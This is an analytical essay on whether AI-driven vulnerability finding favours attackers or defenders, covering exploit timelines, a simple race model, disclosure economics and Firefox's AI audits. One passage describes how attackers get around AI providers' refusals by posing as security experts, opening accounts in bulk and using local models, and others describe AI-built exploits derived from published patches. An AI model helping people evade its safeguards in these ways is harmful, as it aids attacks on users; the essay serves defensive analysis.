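The most quoted evidence that attackers are getting faster is Mandiant's mean time to exploit, the average interval between a patch's release and the first known attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

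Czarniak takes the latest figure to mean that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a patch exists. A mean cannot show that. It can be negative only if it includes zero-days, because attacks on n-days by definition come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, seven of them 22 days before the patch and three of them 28 days after it. The mean is then

(7 × (−22) + 3 × 28) / 10 = −7 days,

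although no attack began anywhere near seven days before a patch. If attackers had instead secretly used one of the seven zero-days for a year, the mean would have been about −41 days.

The proportion of zero-days in this example is realistic. Mandiant found that attackers first used 97 of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 as zero-days (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*).

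The calculation excludes flaws with no known exploitation. At the rate in Google's September study, there would be about 4,300 of these for the ten exploited flaws in the example. A typical flaw therefore has no time-to-exploit value.

A change in the mean can also mislead. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the mean fell from 32 days to five in 2023, partly because zero-days made up more of the exploited flaws and partly because attackers exploited n-days faster. The mean can even rise as the danger grows. If AI helped attackers exploit three more n-days in the example, each three days after its patch, the mean would rise from −7 to about −4.7 days. This matters because most of the growth Google found in 2026 was in n-days.

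The figures for n-days alone are more useful to an owner deciding how quickly to install patches. Of the n-days exploited in 2023, attackers used 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An owner who installed every patch within a week would have fixed about 70% of these n-days before the first known attack.

AI does not explain most of the long decline in the mean, which began before language models could write exploits well. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider breaches to have been the direct result of AI, even in 2025.

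### What still limits attackers

An exploit is useful only against machines that run the flawed software, are within an attacker's reach and are worth attacking. The exploit Google reported in May also required stolen passwords. Mascellino reports that 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, which are often exposed to the internet. Researchers disclosed more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software, but attackers are known to have exploited only a handful of them.

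Attackers often have easier ways in than exploiting software. Mandiant found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and could trace began with a software exploit. Others began with a deceptive phone call or with access left over from an earlier break-in. Better exploit-writing tools give little help to a criminal who can persuade a help desk to reset a password.

AI-written exploits are also unreliable. After developers patched two PHP flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An attacker targeting thousands of websites can tolerate many failures, but repeated failures against one well-monitored target may reveal the attack. Google says the autonomous frameworks leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

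Companies that provide AI models can refuse dangerous requests and close attackers' accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how attackers get around these controls. Some pose as security experts to get help the model would otherwise refuse. Others use software to open accounts in bulk, exploit free trials and share access among many users. Google closes the accounts it catches and recommends looking for the network traffic of services that combine many accounts. But providers can't close accounts for models that run on an attacker's own computer, and exploit_agent used some such models.

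### How long defenders keep a head start

Another way to limit access is to give strong models to vetted defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Google with Gemini 4 Carbon. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Anthropic's limited release as a chance to fix long-standing bugs. Such programs can also help defenders whose work looks like an attack, because many providers block or slow automated security testing by default, according to Czarniak.

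Anthropic's offensive research lead estimated that attackers could have tools comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months of its April 2026 preview, or between October 2026 and April 2027. Nobody seems to have measured defenders' head start directly, which would require knowing what attackers' best private tools can do.

Indirect evidence suggests that the lead over attackers is probably months long and does not cover every kind of attack. Google reported the criminals' zero-day exploit only about a month after Glasswing began, so attackers may not have needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview to make it. By November, exploit_agent was turning patches into exploits and running them. These cases show that restricting one model does not stop AI-assisted attacks, but they do not show that attackers have an equally capable model.

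Competition between AI companies can also shorten defenders' lead. If one company restricts a model while another sells an equally capable one, the restriction gains defenders little time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, did as well as Gemini 4 Carbon on SEC-bench Pro. Cheaper models are also becoming useful for security work, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results on CWE-bench show.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects developers eventually to build such capabilities into their work and make new code much harder to exploit. But he warns of "a critical window of risk" while defenders are still hardening existing software.

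Early access to a restricted model helps defenders most before a fix becomes public, because they can find flaws that attackers' weaker models would miss. Once the patch is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw, which is much easier and may be possible with an ordinary model.

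## Whether hardening can outpace exploitation

An attacker can exploit a flaw before defenders find it, while they are fixing it in private, or after they publish the fix but before everyone has installed it. AI can speed up both attackers and defenders in each period. A simple model of a single flaw helps show where extra speed would protect users most.

### A race over one flaw

Suppose defenders find the flaw at rate d per year and attackers find it at rate a. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. If defenders find it first, they spend T1 years preparing a fix in private. Once they publish the fix, attackers can study it, so they work at a higher rate, b, until a machine's owner installs it T2 years later. The machine stays safe only if attackers fail in all three periods:

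- The chance that neither side has found the flaw by time t is e^(−(a+d)t). Multiplying this by d and integrating over all t from zero to infinity gives the chance that defenders find it first, d/(a+d).
- The chance that attackers do not find it during the private repair is e^(−a·T1).
- The chance that they do not exploit it between publication and installation is e^(−b·T2).

The chance of staying safe is therefore

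P = d/(a+d) × e^(−a·T1) × e^(−b·T2).

If d = 0.5, a = 0.05 and b = 10 per year, with T1 = 0.25 years (three months) and T2 = 0.1 years (about five weeks), the three chances are 91%, 99% and 37%. Their product is 33%.

| Change to the example | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 35% |
| Owners install fixes in half the time | 54% |
| Defenders don't look, and ten years pass | 61% |

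Finding the flaw faster hardly helps, because defenders already find it first nine times out of ten. Most of the danger comes after the fix is published. The last row is e^(−10a), the chance that attackers fail to find the flaw in ten years without help from a published fix. In this example, looking for the flaw is safer than leaving it alone for ten years only if owners install the fix within about two weeks.

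All these numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that attackers exploit every flaw they find, but in Google's September study they had exploited only about one in 431 disclosed flaws. A value of 10 for b is far too high for a typical flaw, though it may be too low for the few that attackers want most. The model also assumes that every fix works and that one flaw is enough for an attack. It leaves out the cost of an attack and treats the rates as constant, even though both sides keep getting better tools.

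### The case against looking

The possibility that looking for flaws does more harm than good is an old worry. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2004) considered a researcher who has just found a flaw and must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure leads to a fix but also to attacks on people who don't install it, at a total cost Rescorla called Cpub. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may later find the same flaw and use it secretly, at an extra cost Cpriv, before it becomes public anyway. With pr as the chance of this rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

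pr × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub.

If secret attacks cost a fifth as much as public ones, for example, pr would have to be above 83%.

To estimate how likely a flaw is to be rediscovered, Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was running out. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws. If the supply is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw, and publishing one only helps attackers.

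Under assumptions that favored disclosure, he estimated from his data that half the flaws would be found in roughly three years. Even then, he thought delay had some value, because people would rather bear a cost later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if a flaw cost at least 12% more when attackers discovered it than when a researcher did.

Rescorla said his data were poor and did not claim to have proved that looking for flaws is a bad idea. He said that faster patching would make it more worthwhile by lowering Cpub, as would fixing flaws without revealing them, although he thought the latter was generally impossible in open-source software.

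### Whether the stock of flaws runs down

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's result on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the version that introduced them. Eighty-seven had been there from the start of the study. People reported these old flaws less often over time, as one would expect if fewer remained. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years.

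Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking for vulnerabilities, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure that effort. The problem may be serious, since Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

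Firefox is now a better test, because its developers have searched it repeatedly with several AI models. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes an early search with Claude Opus 4.6 that led to 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of which were security flaws.

Claude Mythos Preview then found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, meaning ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

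OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified another 81 flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, still contained 167 security fixes (News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes*, 2026). That is well below April's total but more than several months of 2025 combined.

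These figures do not show how many flaws are left, because the later searches used different models and probably different amounts of computing power. Mozilla also changed how it counts flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found itself under one CVE number but now publishes a separate advisory for each. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

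*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a similar experience at a smaller project, radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs. Its maintainer had fixed everything that an OpenAI security program found early in 2026. Anthropic's free scanner then produced 372 more reports, and the maintainer found no false positives among them. Fixing every flaw that one model can find may therefore leave hundreds that the next model can find, and an attacker may also have that model.

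### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Removing a flaw is most useful if attackers would otherwise have found it. When a critic objected in 2004 that researchers often find the same bugs, Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a rare collection of zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret to estimate how often outsiders find the same flaws. They estimated that outsiders found 5.7% within a year. The share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, which is not quite the same as how often another attacker found them.

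That same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris published a higher estimate in *Taking Stock*. They searched more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, many of them in browsers and Android, for repeated reports of the same flaw, and concluded that people independently rediscovered 15 to 20% within a year. The estimates may differ because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. A group that wants its exploits to last has reason to choose obscure flaws, while researchers who report bugs for rewards often search the same popular programs.

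In the model, whether looking for flaws is worthwhile depends on which of these estimates is used. The table uses the other values from the example and Rescorla's assumption that every rediscovery is by an attacker.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw in a year | Safe after ten years if defenders don't look | Safe if defenders find and fix flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 56% | 32% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 20% | 27% |
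| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 11% | 24% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 13% |

Looking for a flaw becomes better than leaving it alone when attackers have about a 12% chance of finding it each year. If attackers had made only half of the rediscoveries in *Taking Stock*, both of its estimates would fall slightly below 12%. But AI is likely to raise the rate, because it lets more people search more code. Once attackers can find most flaws within a few years, leaving them alone won't keep software safe, even if fixing them is also risky.

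The model treats the two searches as independent, but the duplicate reports to Linux suggest that people with similar AI tools often find the same flaws. Fixing those flaws is worth more than an average rate implies. But Groß's comparison of Big Sleep with a fuzzer showed that the overlap is far from complete.

### Why each further flaw costs more

Even if a program has a limited number of flaws, finding the last ones may take too much computing power. Böhme and Falk measured this for fuzzing in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), using almost three hundred open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in about half the time. But the number of machines needed to find additional flaws in the same time grows exponentially with the number of those flaws. If going from one machine to two adds five flaws, finding the next five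 takes four machines, and the five after that take eight.

This rising cost limits attackers too. An attacker with the same fuzzer and budget as a defender will mostly find flaws the defender has already fixed, and the remaining flaws are expensive for either to find.

When one method starts finding fewer flaws, a new method can make them easier to find again. Much of Firefox had undergone extensive fuzzing before AI agents found hundreds of flaws in it, and Mythos Preview found many more than Opus 4.6 had a few weeks earlier. So if developers find fewer and fewer flaws with their current tool, that doesn't mean attackers will have the same trouble with the next model.

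### What happens when both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Its model of software vulnerabilities suggests that the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find each one with the same probability p. Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it and defenders have not, which happens with probability p(1 − p).

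| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws only attackers have found, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

The danger is greatest when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding vulnerabilities, because each side finds many but misses much of what the other finds. Attackers find very little when both sides are weak, and defenders have found almost everything that attackers find when both are very strong. The repeated audits of Firefox and radare2 suggest that much software is now in the middle range. If so, better AI for everyone could increase the danger for a while before reducing it.

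This calculation assumes that both sides have equal tools and that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. Unequal access to models helps the side with the better model. Slow repairs help attackers and can prevent defenders from benefiting even when p is close to 100%.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) describes the current growth in reported vulnerabilities as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. He wrote this after a run of serious disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, that people had started calling "Black October".

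### How much a head start is worth

Defenders with early access to the best models have a temporary advantage. One way to estimate its length is to compare restricted or paid models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards. The UK's AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the strongest closed models on cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research organization Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. Attackers with access to closed models face a shorter delay or none.

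At the example's discovery rate of d = 0.5, defenders would find 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, of the flaws in six months. If AI made them ten times faster, they would find 92%. A short head start can therefore be very valuable, but only to teams that use it intensively and get the fixes to users before it ends. The backlog at Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to get fixes to users that quickly.

### Attacks before users can install the fix

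The patch gap is the interval between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used published fixes to exploit this gap in Firefox. The resulting attack could read files on a computer when its owner merely visited a web page. Developing it took about $1,000 worth of computing power.

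*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* ("GLM 5.3 turns fixes into vulnerabilities", 2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack that worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26. The model needed 12 to 48 hours for each. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, although a stronger model might succeed.

These results mean that T2 should be measured from when the fix becomes visible in the code, which may be days before any owner can install it. In this experiment, even an owner who installed every update immediately could have been too late. The experiment shows what a determined attacker could do, but not how many attackers are doing it.

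Mozilla has tried to shorten the gap by halving the time between major releases and moving to weekly updates, according to Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. It also resumed keeping regression tests secret until a patch ships. These tests check that an old bug has not returned, so they can show an attacker exactly how the bug works.

A full attack on Firefox needs at least two flaws, one to run code in the process that displays a web page and another to escape that process's sandbox. Antipov reports that Mozilla's next plan is to publish fixes for the two layers at different times. An attacker could then learn about only one of the necessary flaws from recent patches and would have to find the other without help.

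At the example's rates, an attacker has a 63% chance of exploiting the flaw behind any one published fix before users install it. If fixes for both layers are public at the same time, the chance of exploiting both flaws is about 40%. If the fixes never overlap, the attacker has to find an unpublished flaw in the other layer within five weeks, and the chance of a complete attack falls below 1%.

That is a large improvement in theory, but it depends on the unpublished flaw being hard to find, which it was not in Epoch's experiment. According to the Russian report, GLM 5.3 found an unpublished sandbox flaw and used it against all six releases. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it. Publishing fixes at different times would not have stopped those attacks, so Mozilla would still have to find such flaws before cheap models do.

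### Patching one flaw or removing a whole class

A patch removes one flaw, but attackers can use it to work out where to look in older versions. Translating a component into safe Rust can remove all its memory errors at once, and it changes so much code that attackers get less precise clues about where any one error was.

Suppose a component has three memory errors, each with the rates in the example. If defenders find and patch them one by one, the chance that attackers exploit none of them is 0.33³, or about 4%. If defenders don't look for the errors, the chance over ten years is 22%. If developers replace the component with a Rust version after one year and owners install it five weeks later, attackers have 1.1 years to find any of the errors. The chance that they exploit none is then e^(−3 × 0.05 × 1.1), or 85%.

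Translation does so well here because the calculation assumes that the new version adds no flaws and that its release doesn't help attackers find the old ones. The second assumption may not last. An AI agent could compare the two versions and look for checks in the Rust code that are missing from the C code. Testing a translation can also expose old flaws, as it did with giflib, and users of the C version then need a patch anyway.

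Old installations remain exposed after a translation, just as they do after a patch. If an owner never updates, the software still has all three errors. But without a published fix to study, attackers have to find the errors at the slower rate, a.

Translation is also slower and more expensive to start. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says the company has led the industry in adopting Rust but cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. Writing only new code in Rust, as Android's developers mostly did, avoids such a rewrite.

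Developers can sometimes remove a class of attacks without translating any code. In JavaScript, many objects share a template called a prototype, and researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes in its more privileged main process. Mozilla made these prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. When it later read the logs of its AI agents, it found that they had tried many times to escape in the same way and failed each time. This is good evidence that such a change keeps working against attackers with better tools. If Mozilla had patched only one case, the agents might have moved on to another.

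### Flaws that AI-written code adds

The model follows a single flaw, but developers keep adding new ones. If they add n flaws a year and people find and remove each flaw at a yearly rate r, the number of flaws eventually settles at n/r. A program that gains 200 flaws a year with r at 0.5 would settle at 400. If AI helps developers write three times as much code of the same quality and doubles r, the number would rise to 600. The program would then be more vulnerable, even though people would be removing 600 flaws a year instead of 200.

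How fast new flaws arrive depends heavily on the programming language. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about one memory error per thousand lines. At that rate, 423,000 lines of new C++ would add about 423 memory errors, as many as all the security bugs Firefox fixed in its record month. The same amount of new Rust, at the rate Vander Stoep reported, would probably add none. People wrote most of the code behind these rates, so the rates for AI-written code may be higher or lower. But they suggest that the choice of language could matter more than whether a person or a model writes the code.

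AI-written repairs add flaws too, though far fewer than they remove. In the FLAWED study, even unreviewed patches for difficult flaws fixed about six flaws for each one they added. Adding large amounts of new code is more likely to increase the total number of flaws than patching old code is.

Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI takes a larger part in development, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws may grow more complicated at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems comprehensible.

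Finding new flaws before release would help most, because nobody would be running the flawed code. In May, Mozilla planned to scan changes automatically as developers submit them, and by October it was checking new changes for defects. Attackers can also scan changes once they are public, but they gain little if developers catch the flaw before it reaches users.

### Who expects defenders to win

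*The zero-days are numbered* makes the strongest optimistic case. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) attributes the argument to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. He argues that attackers have traditionally had an advantage because expert humans could find some flaws that machines could not. An attacker could spend months of human work on one such flaw, but defenders could not do the same for every part of a browser. If AI makes all of these flaws easy to find, that advantage disappears.

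Holley also concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found. Holley does not expect later models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaws that people can't understand, because developers design programs like Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about them.

Firefox's experience gives this argument some support, but few projects share its advantages. Over 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs, Anthropic and OpenAI provided their models for free, and Firefox can deliver updates every week. Even so, security fixes now take up 27% of its engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, remains fairly optimistic because AI has let his team fix flaws before attackers could use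 them.

A finite number of defects may still be too many to find in time. The October experiment also shows a gap in Holley's argument. Finding every flaw does not protect users if an attacker can turn each fix into an exploit before the update reaches them.

The pessimists' best argument is that fixes are hard to deploy. In *a year to fix security*, jyn (2026) agrees that AI can find and fix flaws faster than people can, but says that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". This fits the model, in which shortening installation helped much more than doubling the speed of discovery. The argument applies most strongly to home routers and industrial equipment, whose owners may never install an update. The post treats the problem as urgent because of the release of GLM 5.3-flash, a cheap open-weight model.

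A second pessimistic argument is that repairs can do damage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the huge number of flaws AI finds could lead to more system failures and outages if companies handle them badly. Many system owners already postpone updates because of the same worry.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher whose work Rescorla summarizes, argued earlier that attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, and that this advantage is greatest when a program has a great many flaws that are each hard to find. Holley accepts that attackers had the advantage in the past. He and the pessimists disagree about whether AI can make flaws easy enough to find that defenders can find them all, and the Firefox audits have not gone on long enough to settle that.

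Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, says he does not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he says human researchers would probably be no better than AI at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a program.
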